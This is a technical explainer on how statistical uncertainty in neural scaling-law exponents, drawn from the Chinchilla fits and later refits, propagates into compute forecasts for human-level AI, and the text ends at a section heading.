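# Uncertainty in scaling-law exponents and its effect on compute forecasts for human-level AI

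## What is a scaling exponent, and how does it enter a forecast of human-level AI?

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates an AI model's prediction error to the model's size and the amount of data and computation used to train it. Researchers derive the formula by training a few dozen to a few hundred models of different sizes, recording the error of each and fitting a curve. The curve is usually a power law, meaning that the part of the error that scaling can remove falls in proportion to size (or data, or computation) raised to a fixed negative power. The magnitude of that power is the scaling exponent. AI developers use these curves to plan training runs. Some forecasters also extrapolate them to estimate how much computation it would take to train human-level AI, meaning AI able to automate most human cognitive work. That amount can be many orders of magnitude (factors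 of ten) greater than the computation used in the largest training run to which the curve was fitted, and extrapolating that far makes the estimate very sensitive to small errors in the exponent.

### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its parameters are adjustable numbers, which training changes step by step to raise the probability of the actual next token. If that probability is p, the loss on the token is −ln p. "Loss" on its own means the average over many tokens, measured in nats per token (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). At a loss of 1.92 nats, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens is about one in seven.

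Loss figures from different projects are hard to compare. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) split 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, using a vocabulary of 50,257. A different vocabulary would have produced a different token count and a different loss per token on the same text.

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the whole training run. For the transformer, the standard design of language model, it follows almost directly from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. Kaplan and colleagues counted about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token the model processes, or 2N operations per token. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is about 6N per token, so C ≈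 6ND. By this formula, DeepMind's Chinchilla model, trained in 2022 with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, used about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

### The Hoffmann law

Chinchilla was the product of a scaling study. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to their final losses:

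L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the level that the curve approaches as parameters and data grow without limit. Even a perfect predictor could not know every next word, because people could have continued the same sentence in several ways. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) formalizes this by splitting the loss into the entropy of the text, which depends only on the data, and a divergence that measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The divergence is the reducible loss, L − E. Treating the fitted E as the entropy of the text further assumes that a large enough transformer with enough data could match the true probabilities exactly.

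The other two terms divide the reducible loss by cause. A/N^α is the loss that a model with N parameters would still have after perfect training, because its size limits what it can represent. B/D^β is the loss added by training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample. A and B set the scale of the two terms, while the parameter exponent α and the data exponent β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

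Hoffmann and colleagues reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Theoretical results on two-layer networks and on the convergence of training algorithms gave them reason to look for exponents of around one half, but both measured values were lower. No one has derived these numbers from theory for a real language model. The reported values describe one family of models, trained on one dataset, over the range of the runs.

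An exponent near 0.3 means slow progress. Under the fitted values, with data held at 1.4 trillion tokens, the parameter term falls from 0.36 nats at one billion parameters to 0.16 at ten billion, 0.075 at a hundred billion and 0.035 at a trillion. Each tenfold increase removes a little over half of the remaining term, but the term is a small part of the loss even at one billion parameters. Total loss therefore falls from about 2.20 to 1.87 nats, a drop of 15 percent for a thousand times the parameters.

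### Why the floor has to come off first

Power laws are popular partly because they are easy to recognise on a graph. With unlimited data the Hoffmann law reduces to L − E = A/N^α, and taking logarithms gives

log(L − E) = log A − α log N

which is a straight line with slope −α. This works only for the reducible loss. If E stays in, the logarithm no longer separates into two simple pieces, and the curve flattens as it nears the floor. Its slope at any point is −α times the reducible share of the loss. With the Hoffmann values that makes a slope of 0.11 (ignoring the sign) at 100 million parameters, 0.06 at a billion and less than 0.01 at a trillion, although α has not changed.

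Exponents from different studies are often confused because some studies subtract the loss floor, E, before fitting and others don't. Kaplan and colleagues did not subtract a floor. They fitted power laws to the whole loss, using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and found exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Hoffmann's exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data are much larger because they describe a different quantity, the loss above the floor. Plotted without subtracting E, the Hoffmann curve has a slope of about 0.076 somewhere between 100 million and a billion parameters. The two teams used different data, so the match is only suggestive.

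Subtracting E is difficult because its true value is unknown. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the terms "irreducible" and "reducible" loss for these fits, found a clear floor for some kinds of data. For images shrunk to eight by eight pixels, the floor was about 3.13 nats per token, and the loss above it fell in a straight line on logarithmic axes. For language, even the largest models of the time did not yield a meaningful estimate. E in the Hoffmann law is therefore fitted along with the other parameters, and a wrong value tilts and bends the line used to estimate the exponent.

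### What a standard error is

A scaling exponent is estimated from a limited set of training runs, and a different set would give a slightly different estimate. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value due to the limited sample, if the statistical model is right. When errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of estimates fall within one standard error of the true value, and about 95% fall within two.

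Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the Hoffmann runs from a published figure, refitted the law, and got α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, each with a standard error of 0.02. They estimated the standard errors with the bootstrap, which meant drawing 240 runs at random from the 240, allowing repeats, refitting the curve, and doing this 4,000 times to see how much the answers varied. Two standard errors either side of β give a range of roughly 0.33 to 0.41. Halving a standard error takes four times as many runs, because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs.

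A standard error measures the variation due to which runs happened to be in the sample. It doesn't account for fitting mistakes or the chance that the formula stops holding at larger scale. The original β, for example, was 0.285 before rounding, about four standard errors below the refitted value. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the gap to an optimisation routine that had stopped before it reached the best fit.

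### Three kinds of exponent

α and β describe what happens when parameters or data grow separately. A developer with a fixed budget has to buy both, and this brings in two further exponents, both of which follow from α and β.

The allocation exponent, a = β/(α+β), describes how to divide compute between model size and data. The best model size grows as C^a and the best number of tokens as C^(1−a). Most of the public argument about scaling laws has been about this number. Kaplan and colleagues estimated it at 0.73, which implies that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, which implies that model size and data should each grow by roughly 3.2 times. They attributed the difference to the earlier team's use of one learning-rate schedule for runs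 of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. They tested their result by training Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher.

This led to the rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives a best ratio of tokens to parameters that changes with compute as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). When α and β are nearly equal, this exponent is close to zero, so one ratio can work for many budgets. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget, and that developers who want a model that is cheap to run deliberately train a smaller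 one on far more data.

The compute needed to reach a given loss depends on the compute exponent, γ = αβ/(α+β). When a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and data, reducible loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −γ. This exponent is always smaller than both α and β, because any added compute must be divided between more parameters and more data. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/γ) times as much compute.

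| Exponents | α | β | Allocation exponent a | Compute exponent γ | Compute needed to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.46 | 0.155 | 88 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.51 | 0.178 | 49 times |
| Invented example, both low | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.150 | 102 times |
| Invented example, both high | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.200 | 32 times |

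The two invented rows have the same allocation exponent. Two researchers who held these values would agree on how to allocate a compute budget but disagree by a factor of three on how much compute each halving takes. Since a depends only on the ratio of β to α, knowing a is not enough to determine how much compute to forecast.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) notes that the Hoffmann law is meant for choosing the ratio of parameters to tokens. The paper also tested the law as a predictor of loss by fitting it to smaller runs and checking it against larger ones. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. A forecast of human-level AI needs the law to predict loss across a far wider gap than any in that test.

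### The shape of a compute forecast

Forecasters use compute as their measure for practical reasons. In a 2022 guide to one such forecast, Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, explained that compute has a standard unit, unlike data and algorithms, that its use in AI had grown enormously, and that scaling laws suggest regular returns to adding more of it.

The forecaster begins by choosing a level of performance that would count as human-level. The next move is to translate that level into something that appears in a scaling law, such as a target loss or a number of training tokens, and the last is to solve the law for C. With a target loss L* the solution is

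C = (K/(L* − E))^(1/γ)

where K is a constant that depends on A, B, α and β. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, give the same inversion for any resource. The exponent enters upside down, as 1/γ, so a small γ means a large power, and small changes in γ move the answer a long way. The target also has to sit above E, since the curve never reaches its floor at any finite amount of compute.

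The result is a compute requirement, which is the training compute that would be enough with the algorithms of a stated year. To turn it into a date, the forecaster compares it with the compute expected to be available. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* projects how much money developers will spend on a training run and how many operations a dollar will buy. It multiplies these two figures together with the expected gain in algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. The forecast date is the year in which effective compute overtakes the requirement. The model forecasts "transformative AI", which it defines as AI whose wide deployment would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution.

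Two families of forecast depend mainly on a scaling exponent, but they differ in how they translate scaling laws into a compute requirement for human-level AI. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, extrapolate loss to the point where an expert judge would need a very long sample to tell the model's text from a human's, so α and β together determine the requirement. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, starts from a model that matches the human brain in processing power and uses a scaling law to estimate how much training data such a model would need, so the exponent linking data to parameters matters most.

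## How large are the standard errors on measured exponents?

The best-documented standard errors come from Besiroglu and colleagues, who found errors of 0.02 for α and β, or roughly 6 percent of the exponents. Studies with fewer runs report errors 2.5 to 4 times as large. All of these figures depend on which runs the researchers left out and which formula they fitted.

### Hoffmann's three methods

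Hoffmann and colleagues analysed their runs in three ways, but only one of them yields α and β.

The simplest method finds the model size that gives the lowest loss at each level of compute. The team trained models from 70 million to over 10 billion parameters, with four training lengths for each size that spanned a factor of 16. They smoothed the loss curve of every run and found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. They then fitted a power law relating the model sizes of those runs to compute, which gives the allocation exponent.

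The "IsoFLOP" method holds compute fixed instead. For each of nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the team trained models of different sizes, up to 16 billion parameters, using fewer tokens for the larger ones. At each budget, loss plotted against model size forms a U-shaped curve. The team fitted a parabola to each curve to find its minimum, then fitted a power law to the nine minima. This again gives only the allocation exponent.

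The parametric fit estimates all five parameters of the Hoffmann law at once from the final losses of both sets of runs. For any trial values of the parameters, the formula predicts a loss for each run. The fitting program takes the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses, where 0.01 means the prediction is about 1 percent off, and applies a penalty called the Huber loss. (This measures the misfit of the curve and is separate from the language model's loss.) The penalty grows with the square of the difference up to a threshold, which the team set at 0.001, and in proportion to the difference beyond it. Beyond the threshold, a run that is ten times further off counts about ten times as much, whereas ordinary least squares would count it a hundred times as much. The team found that with a higher threshold the curve followed the low-compute runs too closely and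 predicted larger runs badly.

An optimiser called L-BFGS then adjusts the five parameters to reduce the total penalty. It only takes steps that lower the penalty, so it can stop at a minimum that is not the lowest one. The team therefore ran it from 4,500 starting points and kept the best result. These points formed a grid of five values each for α, β and the logarithm of E and six each for the logarithms of A and B.

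"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimated its errors with a form of bootstrap. It repeated the analysis 100 times, each time on a random 80 percent of the data, and reported the 10th and 90th percentiles of the results. For the allocation exponent, this gave 0.488 to 0.502 with the first method, 0.462 to 0.534 with IsoFLOP and 0.454 to 0.455 with the parametric fit. The last interval should have raised suspicion, because it is by far the narrowest and does not contain 0.4565, the value implied by the study's own unrounded α and β.

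### The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues

Besiroglu and colleagues took their data from a scatter plot in the Hoffmann paper. Each dot represents a training run, and its horizontal position shows the training compute, its vertical position the model size and its colour the loss. They converted the plot to a format that stores coordinates and colours as text, and recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs. The colour scale has only 256 shades, so each loss is known only to within about 0.01 nats. They excluded five runs as outliers and fitted the other 240 with the same penalty, threshold and grid of starting points as the Hoffmann paper.

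| Parameter | Hoffmann, unrounded | Refit, 240 runs (standard error) | Refit with the five outliers, 245 runs (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.018) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.054) |
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.044) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) | 463 (145) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) | 12,530 (61,650) |

In the main refit, α hardly changed, while β and E each rose by about four standard errors. B rose fivefold, but its standard error is so large that this is only 1.3 standard errors. Most of the uncertainty in B comes from the uncertainty in β. The runs determine the size of the whole data term, B/D^β, at the token counts in the sample, so if β is 0.02 higher, B must be higher by a factor of D^0.02 to keep the term unchanged. At 30 billion tokens that factor is 1.6, which is consistent with B's standard error of 62 percent of its estimate.

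These errors depend on how the runs are laid out as well as on how many there are. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when every run uses the same ratio of tokens to parameters. The two parts of the reducible loss then rise and fall together, and the closer α is to β, the harder it is to estimate A and B separately. The paper derives a test of whether a planned set of ratios is spread widely enough, and 13 of the 24 published designs it checked failed. Hoffmann's passed by a wide margin, with 151 ratios from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter. The standard errors of 0.02 therefore come from an unusually good design, and those in other studies are likely to be larger.

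### Why the original interval was too narrow

Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the allocation exponent at 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018. The middle 80 percent of a bell curve spans about 2.6 standard errors, or roughly 0.05 here. The original interval, 0.454 to 0.455, was fifty times narrower. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, an interval that narrow would have needed 2,500 times as many runs as the refit used. That is 600,000 runs, more than a thousand times as many as DeepMind had.

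The optimiser stopped early because the code averaged the penalty over the runs instead of summing it, as Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the Hoffmann study, explained. Averaging does not change the best-fitting parameters, but with 400 runs it makes every improvement 400 times smaller, and the optimiser stops once its improvements fall below a preset tolerance. The bootstrap refits also stopped early, with parameters still close to their starting values, so they gave nearly identical results and the interval was tiny.

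Independent evidence supports the corrected values. The original parametric fit implied that a model of Chinchilla's scale should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. The refit also gives about 20, but for training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, its uncertainty allows anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

Rounding also worsened the published fit. The paper gives β as 0.28, while comments in its source file give 0.2849. The difference is only a quarter of a standard error, but the exponent applies to token counts of around 10¹¹, and (10¹¹)^0.0049 is about 1.13. The rounded formula therefore overstates the data term by 13 percent, or about 0.04 nats, at 100 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues compared the fits by log-likelihood, where higher is better. The rounded formula scored 562, the unrounded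 one 838 and their refit 880, so rounding harmed the fit more than the optimiser did.

Rounding moved β by only a quarter of its standard error, but this spoiled the fit because B did not change with it. Exponents can move much further with little effect on the fit if the other parameters move with them, and the standard error of 0.02 already allows for such joint movements.

### Five runs and a disputed axis

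The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues discarded had the fewest training tokens per parameter, under 0.4. Some had losses up to 70 percent higher than those of models trained with similar compute, which the team could not explain. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) reanalysed the same data in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, also dropped these runs, and attributed the high losses to poor optimisation during training.

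Putting them back raises β from 0.366 to 0.452, more than four times the standard error of the main refit, and leaves α almost unchanged. The standard error of β nearly triples, and that of B grows to five times the estimate of B. (The replication's appendix lists an allocation exponent of 0.512 for this fit too, but the fit's α and β imply 0.57.) The Huber penalty, which is meant to protect against outliers, limits the influence of runs far from the curve but not the leverage of runs at the edge of the data. These runs have so few tokens per parameter that the data term makes up most of their reducible loss, so they strongly affect β and barely affect α.

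Excluding these runs is defensible. If their training failed for reasons unrelated to scale, they contain no information about β, and if the formula breaks down when data is that scarce, a fit for ordinary ratios is better without them. But excluding this 2 percent of the runs moved β by more than two standard errors. A bootstrap on the remaining 240 could not have revealed this sensitivity, because it resamples only the runs that were kept.

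The model sizes were also in dispute. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf* (2024), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, repeated the extraction from the original PDF. Its compute figures matched those of Besiroglu and colleagues to five decimal places, but its model sizes differed by about 10 percent. The vertical axis of the plot has no tick marks, and Besiroglu and colleagues had placed its scale by estimating the midpoints of the text labels. Besiroglu replied that a reference line the blogger had taken to mark 40 billion parameters was at about 39.5 billion, and the blogger agreed that this was enough to produce a difference of that size. The blogger still found the label positions inconsistent with a logarithmic scale, corrected them and reran the bootstrap, which gave an α of 0.33 and a β of 0.37, with standard errors of 0.02 as before. The correction moves α by about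 one standard error at most, so the dispute matters much less than the five outliers.

Even the correct parameter counts are uncertain. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* compares the sizes Hoffmann and colleagues listed for 50 models with those given by a standard formula. The two differ for all 50 models, by 7.4 percent on average and by up to 15.2 percent. Which set was used to refit the law made no significant difference to any of its five parameters. This makes sense because multiplying every N by the same factor changes A but not α.

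Adding the same number to every N, however, changes the fitted α, because it changes small models' parameter counts proportionally more than large ones'. When the researchers added or subtracted up to 40 million parameters (the smallest model has 42 million), α ranged from 0.199 to 0.481, while β stayed within its error bars. Including or leaving out the parameters that represent the vocabulary is roughly this type of error.

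### Newer studies with fewer runs

Few scaling studies have hundreds of runs. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *M3*, trained transformers to predict the next order in a stock market, with 20 runs combining five model sizes (10 million to 1.27 billion parameters) and four amounts of data (1 to 31.9 billion tokens). They fitted the Hoffmann formula and estimated its uncertainty with a residual bootstrap, which keeps all 20 settings, randomly shuffles the leftover errors among them and refits the curve. They repeated this 2,000 times.

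The 95 percent intervals ran from 0.26 to 0.51 for α and from 0.19 to 0.46 for β, which corresponds to standard errors of about 0.065. By the square-root rule, errors of 0.02 with 240 runs should grow by a factor of about 3.5 with 20 runs, to 0.07. The two figures are close, but the agreement may be partly luck because the data and the type of bootstrap differ.

The same fit predicted losses very well, even though its exponents could be a third higher or lower. When Zhang and colleagues left out one model size at a time and predicted its loss from the other four, the error was 0.66 percent on average and 0.53 percent for the largest size. These are percentages of the total loss. At the largest run, the fitted floor makes up 92 percent of that total, so an error of half a percent is about 7 percent of the part that scaling can still remove. Accurate predictions of loss within or just beyond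 the range of the runs are therefore weak evidence that the exponents are accurate.

For language models, the closest recent counterpart is the work of Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*. They trained models on up to 300 billion tokens of mostly English web text. For each combination of model size and amount of data, they tried at least 15 pairs of learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and batch size (how much text goes into each step). They fitted the Hoffmann formula to the best result for each combination and held out their largest model, at 1.7 billion parameters, as a test. Despite this tuning, the standard errors were 0.05 for α and 0.08 for β. E was estimated at 1.42 with a standard error of 0.25, and B at 529 with a standard error of 1,300.

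One likely reason is that the models in the fit differed in size by a factor of about 20, compared with more than 200 in the Hoffmann study. Over a narrow range of sizes, a lower loss floor E with a smaller exponent gives nearly the same curve as a higher floor with a larger exponent, so uncertainty in E makes the exponents uncertain too.

| Study | Runs | α (approximate 95% range) | β (approximate 95% range) |
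|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 240 | 0.35 (0.31 to 0.39) | 0.37 (0.33 to 0.41) |
| The same, with the five outliers | 245 | 0.35 (0.31 to 0.38) | 0.45 (0.34 to 0.56) |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | Best of each size and data budget | 0.28 (0.18 to 0.38) | 0.25 (0.09 to 0.42) |
| Zhang and colleagues (market data) | 20 | 0.38 (0.26 to 0.51) | 0.31 (0.19 to 0.46) |

The bootstrap fails when there are very few points. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* calls a bootstrap on three points "essentially degenerate", because three points almost fully determine the line. Most resamples of three points contain only one or two distinct points, and a straight line fits two points exactly, however noisy they are.

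### What a bootstrap leaves out

A bootstrap treats the recorded losses as a fair sample and the formula as correct. Neither assumption is safe.

Two runs with identical settings end at slightly different losses because each starts from different random parameters and sees the data in a different order. Ajroldi and colleagues measured this variation by training a 50-million-parameter model five times with different random seeds. The losses had a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats at the best settings, and up to three times that with a high learning rate or small batches. Scaling studies rarely repeat their runs, and Zhang and colleagues say their intervals miss this variation because they trained each setting once. The bootstrap does capture some of it through the scatter of points around the curve, but without repeated runs it is impossible to tell how much of that scatter is noise and how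 much comes from a fault in the formula. At the best settings, the seed noise is only about a quarter of the 0.01 nats of precision that Besiroglu and colleagues lost by reading colours off a plot.

Tuning errors are more serious because they can all push results in the same direction. Ajroldi and colleagues found that the best learning rate falls with model size as N^−0.417 when batch size is also optimal, a difference of about 4.5 times between their smallest and largest models. Using one learning rate throughout would worsen the results for models at one or both ends of the range, which would tilt or bend the curve. Every bootstrap sample would contain the same distortion, so the standard error would stay small even though the exponent was wrong.

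The formula may also be wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the line of best results curves slightly, so projections from the smallest models differ from projections from the largest. Barkeshli and colleagues tested the formula on the 240 recovered runs by fitting a separate curve in D for each model size. With two extreme values excluded, the estimates of β ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.085. They should have agreed apart from noise if one β held for all sizes. Each fit used a small share of the runs, so noise must account for some of the spread. But on runs held back from the fit, the formula's squared error was also almost twice that of a small neural network trained to predict loss from N and D. The network's predictions imply a compute exponent of 0.16, compared with 0.178 from the formula.

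Ajroldi and colleagues found a similar fault in their own runs. The errors of the Hoffmann formula grew with data for small models and shrank with data for large ones, which should not happen if the effects of size and data simply add up. They then tried a recent alternative called Skaling, which raises the sum of the two terms to a further power, k:

L(N,D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

The newer formula cut the typical prediction error on the held-out 1.7-billion-parameter model from 0.0174 to 0.0056. The older formula's error was well above the variation between random seeds, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

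The new fit gives α = 0.49 and β = 0.35, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.02. These cannot be compared directly with the earlier values, because k, estimated at 0.41, scales down both new exponents. The compute exponent, which allows a fairer comparison, is 0.133 under the Hoffmann formula and 0.084 under Skaling. However, the floor also drops from 1.42 to 1.03 nats, so the smaller exponent describes a larger reducible loss. The bootstrap standard errors are smaller for Skaling than for the Hoffmann formula, but they measure only how much the parameters vary if Skaling is the right formula. The team tested Skaling on a model less than twice the size of the largest one in the fit, and cautions that it is unclear whether such laws hold at much larger scales.

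## Why can very different exponents fit the same training runs?

The training runs behind a scaling law cover only a few orders of magnitude of compute. Over that range, a curve with a high irreducible loss E and a steep exponent looks almost the same as one with a lower irreducible loss and a shallower exponent. The coefficients A and B also shift to offset changes in the exponents α and β. *Skaling* (2026), which introduced the formula of that name, describes wide regions of parameter settings that fit almost equally well, and notes that this makes E especially hard to estimate.

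### Two curves that agree for three orders of magnitude

When a developer divides compute optimally, the Hoffmann law gives loss as a function of compute alone, L = E + K/C^γ. The table compares two invented curves of this form, with values close to those fitted to real language models. The steeper curve has E = 1.80, γ = 0.18 and K = 2,893. The shallower curve has E = 1.723, γ = 0.16 and K = 1,285.

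| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss on the steep curve | Loss on the shallow curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.900 | 2.895 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.527 | 2.534 |
| 10²¹ | 2.280 | 2.284 |
| 10²² | 2.117 | 2.111 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.938 | 1.909 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.860 | 1.812 |
| 10²⁸ | 1.826 | 1.766 |

If the runs span 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP, the curves cross twice in that range and are never more than 0.008 nats apart. Chance alone can produce a difference of that size. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes five models of 300 million parameters, trained on 200 million tokens, that differed only in their random seeds. Their losses had a standard deviation of 0.008 nats.

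At 10²⁶ FLOP the gap in loss is still only about 0.05 nats, but both curves are nearly flat there, so it corresponds to a large difference in compute. The steep curve reaches a loss of 1.85 at 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 27 times the 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at which the shallow curve does. The steep curve never reaches a loss of 1.80, which the shallow curve reaches at 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A shallower exponent normally means slower progress, but here the lower floor outweighs this. The order reverses if the forecaster sets the target as a distance above the floor. To come within 0.05 nats of its own floor, the shallow curve needs 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 13 times as much as the steep one. Two forecasters who disagree about the exponent therefore can't tell which of them should forecast more compute until they also compare their values of E and their targets.

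The curves agree because the runs measure only two things well. Near the middle of the range is the pivot, the scale at which the fitted curve is best known. The runs pin down the loss there, L₀, and the slope s, meaning the fall in loss per unit of ln C. For a power law with a floor, s = γ(L₀ − E), which rearranges to

E = L₀ − s/γ

A different exponent can match the same level and slope, provided E moves with it. In the example L₀ is about 2.39 and s about 0.107, so lowering γ from 0.18 to 0.16 lowers E by about 0.07. Only the bend of the curve can then separate the two exponents. For two curves that match at the pivot, the gap due to the bend is roughly

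½ s (γ₁ − γ₂) t²

where t is the natural logarithm of compute divided by the pivot. The square makes the gap tiny near the pivot and large far away from it. The refits of the Hoffmann runs moved in the same direction: putting the five outliers back raised both β and E.

The runs do put some limits on E, the loss floor. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted curves with and without a floor to six models from Pythia, a public family of language models each trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the floor cut the exponent nearly in half but made the squared error almost ten times larger. Data of this kind can rule out a floor of zero, though it is much harder to choose between 1.72 and 1.80.

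### Coefficients that follow their exponents

K more than doubles from the shallow curve to the steep one, although γ changes by only 0.02. K has to change with γ for the same reason that B had to change with β in the refit of the Hoffmann runs.

In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in A and α. They trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with five different optimisers (the algorithms that update a model's parameters during training) and fitted the Hoffmann law separately for each. The fit for Scion had α = 0.34, A = 449 and E = 1.80, while the fit for AdamW, the usual choice, had α = 0.49, A = 4,966 and E = 2.11. The other three fits lay in between, and E never decreased as α increased. All five fits had similarly small errors.

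Some of these differences may reflect real differences between optimisers. But when Volkova and colleagues refitted each law with one run removed at a time, A and α changed together along curves of constant A/N^α. For AdamW, the standard deviation across these refits was 4,612 for A, almost as large as A itself, and 0.03 for α. These figures are smaller than standard errors would be, because removing a single run hardly changes the sample. The team proposes estimating the exponents once, with AdamW, and using them for every other optimiser, leaving each with only two free parameters of its own. This makes comparisons between optimisers more stable, but the shared exponents are no more certain than the AdamW fit they came from.

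A and B can also trade off against each other. If every run has the same ratio of tokens to parameters, D = kN, and α equals β, the Hoffmann law collapses to

L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α

and the runs determine only the sum in brackets. Kricheli and colleagues tested the practical effect with about 1,900 small models. One set of runs used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, and the other crossed ten model sizes with 12 amounts of data. The narrow set gave the closer fit to its own runs, explaining 98.5 percent of the variation in loss compared with 95.3 percent for the grid. On held-out runs the order reversed, with 83.7 percent for the narrow set and 93.2 percent for the grid. For models trained on Wikipedia, one pair of fits gave allocation exponents of 0.36 from the narrow set and 0.68 from the grid. Even the grid's answer is doubtful there, because its E ended up at zero, the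 lowest value the fitting program allowed.

This ambiguity matters less for a compute forecast than the one between E and the exponents. A forecaster who assumes the same ratio of tokens to parameters at every scale needs only the combined term, which such runs determine, whereas the trade-off with E affects the forecast at any ratio.

### How Mlodozeniec and Frei searched for rival fits

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured how far such rival fits diverge on published data. They call the problem a Rashomon effect, statistician Leo Breiman's term for many different models fitting the same data about equally well.

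The fitting loss is the average penalty for the gaps between predicted and observed losses. Minimising it is a non-convex problem with local minima besides the global one, so the standard procedure runs L-BFGS from a grid of starting points. A finer grid makes finding the global minimum more likely, but it doesn't show how far the result is from that minimum, or whether very different parameters would fit nearly as well.

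Mlodozeniec and Frei used branch and bound, which can prove how close a fit is to the minimum. They first rewrote the formula so that raising any parameter can only raise the predicted losses. They replaced α with e^(−α) and A with the size of the parameter term for the smallest model in the data, and made the corresponding changes to β and B.

The algorithm then starts with a box that contains every parameter setting under consideration. Because of the rewriting, one corner of the box gives the lowest prediction for every run and the opposite corner gives the highest. If a run had a loss of 2.12 and the predictions within a box range from 2.20 to 2.50, every setting in that box misses the run by at least 0.08. Averaging these unavoidable penalties over all the runs gives a lower bound on the fitting loss anywhere in the box. If that bound is higher than the fitting loss of the best fit found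 so far, the algorithm discards the box. Otherwise it keeps the box. It repeatedly halves the box with the lowest bound along its widest side, and stops when the best fit is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest remaining bound. No setting in the original box can then beat that fit by more than the tolerance.

They applied this to four sets of runs.

| Runs | Number fitted | Training compute (FLOP) |
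|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann IsoFLOP runs | 123 | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ |
| Meta's Llama 3 scaling study | 133 | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 1 × 10²² |
| Delphi, an open scaling suite | 81 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ to 3.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Apple's models trained on the DCLM web dataset | 149 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ to 3.8 × 10²² |

Running the standard procedure on each set of training runs from 5⁵ (3,125) starting points, the closest match to the original Hoffmann grid, gave fitting losses between 2 and 180 percent above the minimum. More starting points usually improved the fit, but on the Llama 3 runs, a grid of 32 points found a better fit than the grid of 3,125.

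Next they looked for other settings that fitted at least as well as the standard result, and kept the two that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the compute of the largest run, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. The band between the two curves is the prediction envelope. The compute needed to reach a target loss differed across the band by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

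### What a prediction envelope measures

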